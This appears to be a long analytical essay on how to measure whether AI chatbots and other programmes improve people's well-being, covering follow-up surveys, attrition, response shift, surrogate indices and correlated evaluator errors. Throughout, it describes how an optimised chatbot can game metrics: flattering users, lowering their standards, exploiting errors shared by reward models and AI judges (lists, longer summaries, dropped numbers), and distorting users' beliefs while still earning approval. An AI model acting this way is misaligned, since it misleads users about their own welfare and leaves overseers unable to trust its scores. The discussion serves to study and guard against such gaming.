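*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how ratings change with real use. It reports two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

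The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the friendly end, it joked, talked about its supposed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in building a bond. At the other end, it was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, and to discuss either personal matters or British policy.

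In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people were tiring of the relationship-seeking versions and warming to the distant ones. The gap in attachment, however, widened over the month. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and they became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

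None of this improved their emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being into one score for emotional health and another for social health. After four weeks, neither score differed detectably between the friendly and distant versions. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small benefit. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy.

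Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. But a developer who asked the same question at the twentieth conversation would still have chosen a friendly version, by 4 points instead of 11. If the developer had asked how much people would miss the chatbot, the friendly versions would have won by more than at the start. A delay therefore helps only if the later question is about how people are doing, because ratings of the product can stay favourable for a long time even if its users don't benefit.

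The researchers paid ordinary adults to have short daily conversations, so the trials provide little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours a day. The comparison between a month of conversations and a single one is also weaker than the rest, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

### Advice that people follow without lasting benefit

A person can follow advice and feel no better for it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had asked for advice said they had followed it, as did more than 60% of those whose advice was high-stakes.

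Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than people who had chatted about hobbies, but the two groups did not differ at the follow-up. Scoring the chatbot on immediate well-being would have penalised it for discussing difficult subjects, and rewarding it for that score would have taught it to change the subject. Asking again later avoided this error too, but it also showed that advice most people acted on did them no more good than chatting about hobbies.

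The trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than nothing, because every participant talked to one. Participants' claims to have followed advice are also an imprecise measure, since almost 60% of the hobby group made them too. And any effect of one conversation is hard to detect among everything else that happens in two or three weeks.

Other AI products have produced gains that last beyond a single session. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students. The app helped sustain positive feelings but made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety or anger. The analysis included everyone who was offered the app, however little they used it, which prevents a developer from counting only the keenest users.

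### The people who don't come back

Attrition, the loss of respondents between survey rounds, is the most obvious drawback of waiting. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) describes a study of about 2,000 Claude users. According to A News, the company surveyed 2,192 people in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September.

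A second round can be smaller because people dropped out or because researchers planned to question only a subsample. For Character.AI, Zhang and colleagues didn't plan a subsample; they invited everyone who had agreed to further contact. Anthropic's drop also looks like attrition, since Diario TI lists the 28% completion rate among the study's acknowledged limitations and adds that people who had cut down on Claude dropped out more often.

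| Study | Time to follow-up | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | About 95% |
| Kirk and colleagues, daily conversations | 4 weeks | 91% |
| Kirk and colleagues, single conversation | About 5 weeks | 87% |
| Anthropic | 6 months | 28% |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | 37% |

The passage of time only partly explains why so many people missed the second round. Zhang and colleagues recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and almost 60% of their first-round respondents had stopped using the site by the second. More than 90% of the 480 or so who were still active answered. A survey body that had kept phone numbers or postal addresses might have reached many of the others.

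Character.AI users who were happier in the first round were less likely to return for the second, as were heavier users. Comparing everyone's first answers with the returning users' second answers would therefore make well-being appear to have fallen, even if nobody's had changed. Because the survey body knows how everyone answered the first time, it can correct for this by giving more weight to the happy and heavy users who did return. Zhang and colleagues used a related statistical correction, but they note that it can't remove bias from differences they did not observe.

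The damage is greater when people leave because of what happened after the first round. Suppose 1,000 people start a coaching programme with an average life satisfaction of 6.5. It helps 800, who rise to 7, and harms 200, who fall to 4. The true average is now 6.4, so the programme has done slightly more harm than good. The follow-up survey gets replies from 60% of the people the programme helped, but only 20% of those it harmed.

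| | Helped (7.0) | Harmed (4.0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 800 | 200 | 6.4 |
| People who reply | 480 | 40 | 6.8 |

The programme appears to have raised satisfaction by 0.3 points. If both groups gave the same answers at the start, weighting by those answers can't correct for who is missing. The survey body can instead pick a random tenth of the 480 people who didn't reply and spend its money on reaching them by phone or in person. If all 48 answer, about 32 will have been helped and 16 harmed, which gives an average of 6.0. Weighting the 520 original replies by 0.52 and this follow-up average by 0.48 gives 0.52 × 6.77 + 0.48 × 6.0 = 6.4, the correct figure.

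A company that surveys only its current users can also easily improve its next result by helping unhappy users leave. The survey body should therefore fix the list of people at the start and keep surveying them even if they leave the platform. Zhang and colleagues did this, and 108 of their 439 returning respondents no longer used the platform.

### What caused the change?

A follow-up score reflects everything that happened in the meantime. In Anthropic's surveys, confidence in one's own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale between March and September, and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the fall. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* points out that many young people start a course or a job in September, which would make anyone feel less capable for a while. The study had no comparison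 group of people who don't use Claude, so it can't separate this explanation from any effect of using Claude.

The product also changed during those six months. In the spring, Claude gave flattering replies in 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's. By September, those rates had fallen to 1% and 0.5%. Even a clear change in well-being would have been hard to trace to any one version of the model. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem because they had no information about changes to Character.AI during their study. They found that people who stayed heavily engaged with AI companions reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people. But people who are already becoming isolated may also turn to a chatbot.

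Random assignment solves most of this. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness compared with the shorter one, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. Both groups lived through the same news and weather, so those could not explain the difference.

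Most of these participants used AI mainly for practical tasks. During the break they asked other people for help and spent more time socialising. A rating of a single chat could not have captured this effect, because the loss was in missed conversations with friends and colleagues. The evidence is modest (p = 0.03 and 0.02), and participants knew how long their break was, which may have influenced their answers.

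Even a randomised follow-up provides very little information for training. An immediate rating shows which of two responses a person preferred, but a life satisfaction score from someone who has exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot doesn't show which messages affected it. To detect a difference of 0.1 points between two versions of a model, a developer needs the 12,800 replies calculated earlier, and together they provide only one comparison.

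The results of that comparison also come late. Luettgau and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 and published their results in November 2025. If a developer replaces its model every few months, a one-year follow-up will always describe a model that most people no longer use. Developers can still use it to learn which kinds of behaviour do harm, but not to stop a bad update in its first week.

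### When the same answer means something else

People's standards can change between surveys. A man with chronic back pain might call a bearable day a 5 at first and an 8 two years later. Health researchers call this response shift and usually divide it into three kinds. In recalibration, also called rescaling, the numbers come to stand for different levels of well-being, as in his case. In reprioritisation, he gives more weight to his grandchildren and less to the football he can no longer play. In reconceptualisation, he changes his mind about what well-being is, perhaps deciding that it is more about peace of mind than getting things done.

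Only rescaling is clearly an error. If the man feels exactly as he did before and has merely stopped expecting better, the rise from 5 to 8 does not reflect any improvement in his life. But if he has found new things to care about and now enjoys his days, his life has improved by his own standards, and a designer who adjusted his score to remove that improvement would be overruling him.

Rescaling can hide real gains too. A course that teaches care home residents what good care looks like might lead them to rate the staff lower, even as the staff improve. Random assignment doesn't protect against this, because only the residents who took the course change their standards.

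In a "then-test", people rate their earlier situation again at the follow-up. If a patient answered 5 before treatment and answers 5 now, but says that by today's standards she started at 3, she has improved by 2 points. The test is easy to run, but it depends on memory, and people who have put effort into a programme like to believe that it worked. An optimiser can encourage that belief by reminding users how unhappy they were when they started.

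### Anchoring vignettes

An alternative is to have all respondents rate the life of the same invented person on the scale they use for their own. A short description of that person, called an anchoring vignette, might read, "Maria has a steady job and sees friends once a week. Her back hurts on most days." Suppose a man rates himself 5 and Maria 6 in the first round, then himself 7 and Maria 8 a year later. Maria's life hasn't changed, so his standards probably have, and the rise in his own score is no evidence that he is better off. If he had still rated Maria 6, the rise would be stronger evidence that his life had improved.

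When a survey includes several vignettes, researchers can ignore the numerical ratings and record only where each respondent ranks among the invented people. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues used this approach in the early 2000s to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. In the raw answers, Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexicans did, even though Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had ruled for decades. The order reversed once the researchers compared people's answers with their ratings of the vignettes.

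The method assumes that respondents understand each vignette the same way in every round, and that they apply the same standards to invented people as to themselves. The second assumption is weaker for a well-being objective. A chatbot that keeps telling a lonely man that *he* doesn't need friends may lower his standards for his own life but not for Maria's. His rating of his own life would then rise without any improvement in it, and the rise would look real because his vignette ratings hadn't changed.

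An optimiser that knows the vignettes can do more damage by changing how people rate them. If a chatbot convinces its users that people like Maria are miserable, they will rate her lower, and their own well-being will seem to have improved by comparison. The survey body should therefore write many vignettes, draw a few at random for each round and keep the rest secret. It also has to reuse some vignettes across rounds, or it can't tell a change in standards from a change in the vignettes.

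### How a long delay helps the optimiser

Hopes fade with time, but an optimiser that stays in contact with people can keep lowering their standards. A pain clinic can tell patients at every appointment that some pain is normal at their age. A companion chatbot can spend months assuring a user that hardly anyone has close friends these days. Both statements may be well meant and even true, but they will raise satisfaction scores without relieving anyone's pain or loneliness.

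Suppose raised hopes add 1.5 points to a rating on the first day, and this error halves every week, while lowered standards add 0.05 points a week. In this invented example, waiting longer to ask again reduces the first error but increases the second.

| Weeks after the advice | Error from hopes | Error from standards | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
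| 4 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 26 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The total is smallest after a little over four weeks. By six months it is nearly as large as on the first day, and it is harder to notice because a half-year follow-up seems much more rigorous than a thumbs-up.

The standards error grows only while the optimiser has influence, so contact matters as much as time. Luettgau and colleagues' participants had one conversation and no further contact before the follow-up, whereas someone who talks to the same chatbot every day until the survey is still exposed to its influence. The survey body could arrange for a random subset of users to take a break from the chatbot before the final questions, much as Zhao and colleagues did. People who recover their old standards during the break would then give lower scores than people who kept using the chatbot. A break can also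 change well-being itself, as it did for loneliness in that study, so the survey would still need the vignettes to distinguish a change in well-being from a change in standards.

Delayed judgements of an experience also rely on memory, so the peak-end rule applies to them at least as much as to immediate ones. Asking people how they are now, rather than how good the programme was, avoids much of this problem.

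### Predicting the late answer from early signals

Developers and governments that can't wait a year may try to predict what people will say. They can use a surrogate index, which predicts a late outcome from several early signals. To build one, researchers use past data that include both the early signals and the late outcome to estimate how much weight each signal should get. They then apply those weights to people whose late outcome is still unknown.

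In 2019, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues tested whether early results could be used to estimate long-term effects, using a job-training programme in California that already had nine years of results. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. This method works if the programme affects the later outcome only through the early results, and if the relationship between the two is the same for new participants as for old ones.

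Medicine has a famous case where relying on an early signal failed. Heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A large randomised trial later found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo. The drugs improved the early signal but reduced survival in another way.

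A well-being index can fail in the same way, and an optimiser will actively look for the failure. Suppose past data give the formula

predicted satisfaction after a year = 2 + 0.4 × satisfaction after a week + 0.2 × evenings with friends per week.

A user who answers 6 after a week and sees friends on two evenings gets a prediction of 4.8. If flattery raises her first answer to 8, the prediction rises to 5.6. If the chatbot also takes up so much of her time that she sees friends only once a week, the prediction is 5.4, still higher than the original 4.8. A developer who trained the chatbot on the index would reward it for a change that may leave her worse off, long before anyone could ask her again.

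The weight of 0.4 was correct for people who were satisfied after a week because their lives were going well, but that doesn't justify using it for people whom a chatbot has flattered. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, relationship-seeking models improved people's mood after conversations and made them like the chatbot more and want to continue. All three effects would be natural to include in an index, but none led to better health after a month.

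The survey body can limit the damage by collecting real follow-ups from a random sample of people under every new policy or model. If the index predicts that version B will beat version A by 0.4 points and the follow-ups show no difference, the index's weights no longer hold and need to be re-estimated. A surrogate index saves time between these checks but can't replace them, and its weights go out of date faster when the optimiser is more powerful.

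### How long to wait

The right delay depends on how soon the consequences appear. A shopper knows within days whether a television suits her, while someone who retrains as a nurse may need several years. The last follow-up should be late enough to detect the serious harm that takes longest to appear. The HCAHPS hospital survey, for example, often reaches patients too early to reveal dependence on painkillers.

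| What people received | First follow-up | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a purchase | After a week of use | At the end of the return period |
| Advice about a quarrel | After 2–4 weeks | After 3–6 months |
| A companion chatbot | After a month | After a year, including people who have left |
| Education or retraining | At the end of the course | One year and several years after it |

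A pilot study can improve on these starting intervals. The survey body can question different random groups after two weeks, two months and a year to see when the difference in scores between the new policy and the old one stops changing. If scores keep rising after that and vignette ratings rise with them, standards are probably drifting and waiting longer does more harm than good.

Budget also limits how long the follow-up survey can wait. If only 30% of people will still answer after a year, it may be better to spend the same money on reaching 90% after three months. A programme whose main effects take longer than three months to appear needs a later, more expensive follow-up, with secure contact details, payment for the later rounds and a search for people who don't reply.

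The optimiser should not choose when the follow-up survey takes place. A manager who can choose between a three-month and a six-month follow-up after seeing early results will choose whichever looks better. The survey body should fix the range of dates before the programme starts and pick each person's date at random from that range.

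## Check the answers against behaviour and records

If a chatbot has slowly lowered a man's standards, he may still give it top marks a year later, even if the interviewer is honest and the survey date is unpredictable. To catch that error, the survey body needs evidence other than his own opinion, such as how well he sleeps, how his sister thinks he is doing or what the chatbot has been telling him. Comparing survey answers with this evidence is called triangulation, and it works only if the indicators go wrong for different reasons.

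A set of indicators can look varied and still fail that condition. In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, the blogger amandango proposes a public ranking of AI products. After each conversation, users would say how it made them feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices, and whether they achieved what they wanted. amandango argues that more metrics are more likely to cover the weaknesses of any one. This helps with omissions, since a question about choices can pick up what a question about feelings misses, but it doesn't help against flattery, because the same flattered person answers all three questions at the same moment.

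### How much an extra indicator adds

Suppose a survey body averages k indicators. Each has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of the average then has variance

s²(1/k + (1 − 1/k)r).

With s² set to 1, this gives:

| Number of indicators | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 |

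Averaging five indicators removes four-fifths of the error variance if their errors are unrelated, but only two-fifths if the correlation between errors, r, is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more indicators cannot bring the variance below half that of a single indicator. In general, k indicators are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. When r is 0.5, five are equivalent to about 1.7, and the equivalent number approaches 2 as more are added.

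Researchers have measured r for panels of AI models that grade text. A developer might use such a panel to check conversations for harm. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models, which made the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on fewer than one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same family and at 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

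A majority vote doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right less often than the best single model (84.3% versus 90.5%) because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

People tend to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 2.1 for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

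### Why an optimiser finds the shared error

The formula describes errors that arise by chance. But an optimiser keeps whatever raises the score, so the shared part of the error matters more than its size suggests.

Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a chatbot that are all equally good for users and keeps the one with the highest average on five indicators. If each indicator's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's average will be too high by about 1.1 points when the correlation between errors, r, is 0, and by about 1.9 when r is 0.5. Of those 1.9 points, 1.6 come from the error that all five indicators share. Averaging cancels most of the separate errors, so the top-scoring versions tend to be those that all five indicators overrate.

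*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general limit for this kind of search. If the average's error has variance v and tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the highest-scoring of K candidates is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant bias. This limit grows slowly with K. In the example, testing 10,000 versions instead of 100 raises the overstatement from 1.9 points to about 3.

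Training a system on the average of several indicators also favours tricks that raise all of them at once. With five indicators, a trick that adds a point to each raises the average by a full point, while one that adds a point to a single indicator raises it by 0.2, so training reinforces the first trick five times as strongly. A correlation measured before anyone had a reason to raise the score can therefore be too low, because the system's tricks add a new source of shared error.

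### An early test with reward models

In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model, a program that predicts which responses people will prefer, and use its scores in place of fresh human ratings. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether averaging several reward models would make them harder to game. The researchers trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random starting values and the sample of text they learned from. For each task, they turned each language model into five reward models, all using the same human judgements.

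The 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary responses. They disagreed much more after a chatbot had trained against one of them, as one would expect if each had its own errors for the chatbot to exploit.

Averaging scores from several reward models did help on a task of summarising Reddit posts, where the researchers generated several summaries and kept the one with the highest score. A larger evaluation model rated that summary above the original system's 85.3% of the time when the score came from a single reward model, 87.3% when it was the average of five models with the same initial training, and 90% when the five had separate initial training. Separate initial training made the models' errors more varied, which made the average more useful.

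Training a chatbot on the average of five reward models did not remove the errors that all five shared. About 8% of the answers that human raters had compared contained lists, and lists were no more common in the answers they preferred than in the ones they rejected. After training, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. When the aim was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a summary with little information contains few mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes responses so far from the original examples that every reward model extrapolates wrongly in the same direction.

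A separate language model that had not learned from the same human judgements as the score detected more gaming than the evaluation model that had. A check can miss gaming if it shares the score's errors.

Those reward models were tiny by today's standards, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics, with a reward averaged over four evaluators from different developers. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how a slight weakness in an AI judge can become a fixed rule in a model trained on its verdicts, much as a tolerance for lists became a habit of writing them.

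Using better models as judges may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A well-being objective therefore also needs other kinds of evidence, such as behaviour and records.

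### Behaviour, records and other people

The Hume Initiative's guidelines list many possible checks on self-reports, including sleep quality, illness, job loss, self-harm and facial expressions. They also require that improving one measure not worsen another. They barely cover what happens once a developer trains on these measures, so the last column is based on reasoning about incentives rather than on experiments.

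| Indicator | What it can catch | How an optimiser could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Continued use | People who rate a product politely and then drop it | Build habits, send notifications, make users' history hard to move elsewhere |
| Regret and cancellation | Harm that people recognise later | Hide the cancel button, or keep people from learning what went wrong |
| Sleep | Late-night use and stress that people don't connect with the product | Recruit good sleepers, or shift use to the early morning |
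| Health records | Serious harm, including harm to people who ignore surveys | Discourage people from seeing a doctor |
| Reports from friends | Withdrawal or changed behaviour that the person hasn't noticed | Let users choose a friend who likes the product |
| Coded conversations | Flattery and bad advice that the user sincerely welcomed | Learn the phrases that coders approve of |

Continued use is good evidence of what people want only if they choose under the right conditions. It appeals to companies because they already record it, and to many economists because it is a choice rather than an opinion. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes the ideal choice as one made with full information, enough time to think and no temptation. Opening a companion app at one in the morning meets none of these conditions. In Kirk and colleagues'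 trials, people went on wanting a friendly chatbot that did not improve their health.

Cancellation is more informative because the user has to give something up, but a low rate can mean that people are content or that they can't work out how to cancel. The survey body can tell these apart by trying to cancel a few accounts itself and timing how long it takes.

Health records avoid many of the errors in a survey. A record of an antidepressant prescription doesn't depend on the patient's mood on the day of a survey, and records also cover people who never answer questionnaires. Their main weakness is that serious events are rare. If 1 in 100 users normally gets a new prescription for depression in a year, detecting a rise to 1.1 in 100 takes about 160,000 people in each group, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes.

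Records can also look worse when users are getting better help. A chatbot that persuades depressed users to see a doctor will raise the number of diagnoses, and one that assures them they are fine will lower it. A developer rewarded for fewer diagnoses would end up with the second chatbot. Counting emergency admissions as well would catch some of the people whose illness went untreated.

A report from a friend or relative is useful because that person hasn't been talking to the chatbot. The chatbot never told the man's sister that the quarrel was all her fault, and she knows whether he has apologised. But she has her own interests, and may say he is doing badly because he has started to stand up to her. It is safer for the survey body to ask several people, picked at random from a list he wrote before he started using the product. If he has lost touch with all of them a year later, that is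 also evidence about how he is doing.

Some errors affect every indicator because they come from who is measured. If unhappy users leave a study, it also loses the data on their poor sleep and the reports from their worried friends. Average satisfaction, sleep and friends' reports then all improve, and their agreement looks like strong confirmation. Health records avoid this error if the survey body fixes the list of people at the start and checks the records of everyone on it, including those who leave.

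### Coded conversations against thumbs-up clicks

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, is the largest comparison of user approval with another kind of evidence. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Confirming a delusion, for example, counted as severe distortion of beliefs.

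Severe cases were rare but not negligible for a product with this many users. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. They made the comparison with approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, 79.8% of which had a thumbs-up.

| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
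| Signs that distortion happened | 0.048% | None detected | 0.018% |
| Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Approval where distortion seemed to have happened | Above average | Below average | Below average |

The first column is the most worrying for survey design. Most users who had come to believe something false kept believing it and expressed no regret, so they continued to approve. A delayed rating or a question about regret would not have caught this error, because users would first have to know about it, but someone reading the conversation can notice it.

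The share of rated conversations with a thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Over roughly the same period, conversations coded as having moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common. A company that tracked only the ratings would have seen steady improvement. This doesn't show that one trend caused the other, since Claude may have become more useful in general, and the people who leave ratings may have changed.

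The study can't show how users would have rated a less distorting reply to the same message. Sharma and colleagues found a milder result than the clicks suggest when they tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into distorting replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to choose among them. Increasing the number of replies to choose from had little effect on how often the chosen reply was distorting, so the reward model neither encouraged the problem nor corrected it.

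Coding is also prone to error. More than 95% of the AI ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. In the experiment with 360 conversations, the AI grader sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained on those grades could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

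The coders were also Claude models judging Claude's conversations, and models from the same family tend to share errors. A developer can reduce this risk by using models from another company and asking people to read a random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to it. Even a perfect coder is limited to what people type. If the man tells the chatbot that his sister started the quarrel when she didn't, the coder can't detect the error.

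### An index, a set of floors or an alarm

A survey body that uses several indicators has to decide what to do when they disagree. It can combine them into one score with a weighted index, set floors that a programme has to meet on every indicator, or set an alarm that triggers an investigation when the indicators diverge.

Suppose a developer compares three new versions of a chatbot with the old one. Each figure is the change from the old version, in standard deviations, and the index weights all three indicators equally.

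| Version | Life satisfaction | Sleep | Friends' reports | Index | Floor: no indicator may fall | Alarm: gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: modest improvement | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Passes | No |
| B: flattery | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Fails | Yes |
| C: unhappy users left | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | Passes | No |

The flattering version scores higher on the index than the honest improvement because a large gain on one indicator makes up for losses on the others. An optimiser will look for the indicator that is easiest to raise and raise it as far as possible. Floors and alarms both stop version B, but nothing in the table stops version C.

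Floors can produce false failures. If nothing has changed and each of five indicators has a 5% chance of falling below its floor by bad luck, the chance that at least one does is up to 23%. Lower floors reduce these false failures but leave more real harm undetected. Floors also give an organisation no reason to improve an indicator that already passes.

Developers sometimes turn floors into a reward by training on whichever indicator is currently lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this with their five reward models and found that it generally did worse than the alternatives, while a plain average was usually the best or close to it. But all five models were meant to measure the same thing. The case for not letting one indicator compensate for another is stronger when the indicators measure different things, such as satisfaction and self-harm.

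An alarm is only as good as the independence of its indicators. In Afrin and Shihab's model, the variance of the average's error and the expected disagreement between indicators always add up to s². For five indicators with s² = 1:

| Correlation r | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The indicators agree most closely when their average is least reliable. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. If every indicator rises by 0.4, the data fit a real gain of 0.4 exactly as well as a shared error of 0.4. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, preferably from two sources with unrelated errors, because noise in a single source looks just like an error that all the indicators share.

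When the indicators disagree, it is better to investigate than to penalise the disagreement in training. A penalty would reward the chatbot for moving all the indicators together, and the easiest way to do that is through the error they share.

A sensible combination for most programmes is to set floors for serious harms such as self-harm or hospital admission, use an alarm for everything else, and use an index only to choose between options that pass both.

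### Who sets the weights?

An index needs weights, and someone has to choose them. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, propose taking them from the public's own choices:

1. Researchers list the fundamental aspects of well-being, drawing on psychology, philosophy and economics.
2. People rate each aspect of their own lives.
3. People choose between pairs of options that combine different changes, such as better health with less freedom or the reverse.
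4. Researchers infer from these choices how much of one aspect people would give up for another. They multiply the change in each aspect by its weight and add up the results.

About 4,600 Americans made such choices. Their choices gave high weights to aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom, as well as to happiness and life satisfaction. If parents care about their children's prospects, the index can count those prospects directly. This addresses the problem of the city that moved money from schools to parks because its single question undervalued schooling.

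Small changes in the weights can reverse a decision, so a minister who could adjust even one weight could decide a policy without changing any survey answers. Suppose a policy of better-paid night shifts raises people's sense of security by 2 points and lowers the quality of family life by 1. With weights of 0.3 for security and 0.5 for family, the index rises by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If the weight on family is 0.7, the index falls by 0.1.

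Taking the weights from respondents moves some of this power from ministers to the public, but the body that runs the exercise keeps much of it because it writes the list of aspects. Any aspect left off the list gets a weight of zero. If the list contains health, energy and freedom from pain as separate items, people may value each one highly, and the index then counts the benefit of a painkiller three times. Average weights also override people with unusual values, such as someone who wants solitude more than family life.

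*Life satisfaction and sustainability* defends the single question because respondents who rate their satisfaction weigh everything in their lives themselves, whereas an index can become a collection of its designer's favourite goals. It also argues that people are poor judges of how hypothetical changes would affect them, which counts against weights that come from hypothetical choices. This is a serious objection, but a single question has weights too, hidden in the answers where nobody can inspect them. With an index, people can at least see and dispute the weight given to family life, for example.

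The weights also describe small changes from where people are now. Someone with little security might give up one evening with the family to get more, but would refuse to give up a tenth evening. The weights stop being accurate when an optimiser changes one aspect of well-being a lot, so the survey body has to estimate them again as conditions change. It should survey people outside the optimiser's influence, because otherwise a companion chatbot could raise its score by persuading users that friends don't matter much.

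A practical safeguard is to recalculate the result with a range of plausible weights and pay only if it stays positive. The night-shift policy would fail this test.

### Effort moves to what the score measures

Adding indicators also changes what people do. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Their best-known illustration is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, so the teacher spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

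A simplified version shows how this works. A nurse puts effort a into courtesy, which the patient survey measures, and effort b into planning what patients will need at home, which it doesn't. She cares about both, and each unit of either is worth 3 to her. The hospital adds a bonus p for each unit of a. Her effort costs her ½a² + ½b² + ½ab, where the last term means that work on one task makes the other more tiring. She does best by choosing

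a = 2 + 4p/3 and b = 2 − 2p/3.

Suppose a unit of planning does patients three times as much good as a unit of courtesy, so that their total benefit is a + 3b.

| Bonus p | Courtesy a (the score) | Planning b | Total effort | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The nurse works harder as the bonus grows, and the score triples, but patients end up a quarter worse off. She hasn't lied, coached anyone or altered any data, so an auditor would find that she works hard and that the score is true.

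If the hospital could also measure planning and paid 1.5 for each unit of both, the nurse would put 3 into each, and the benefit would rise to 12. In practice, the hospital would have to use a measure like the number of patients who need to come back within a month, which depends heavily on luck. Holmström and Milgrom's full model includes this kind of noise. A bonus based on a noisy measure makes the nurse's pay less predictable, and a cautious employee wants compensation for that risk, so the best bonus on planning is small. The bonus on courtesy then has to be small as well, or she will again neglect planning in favour of courtesy. If an important task can't be measured at all, a fixed salary may be better than any bonus.

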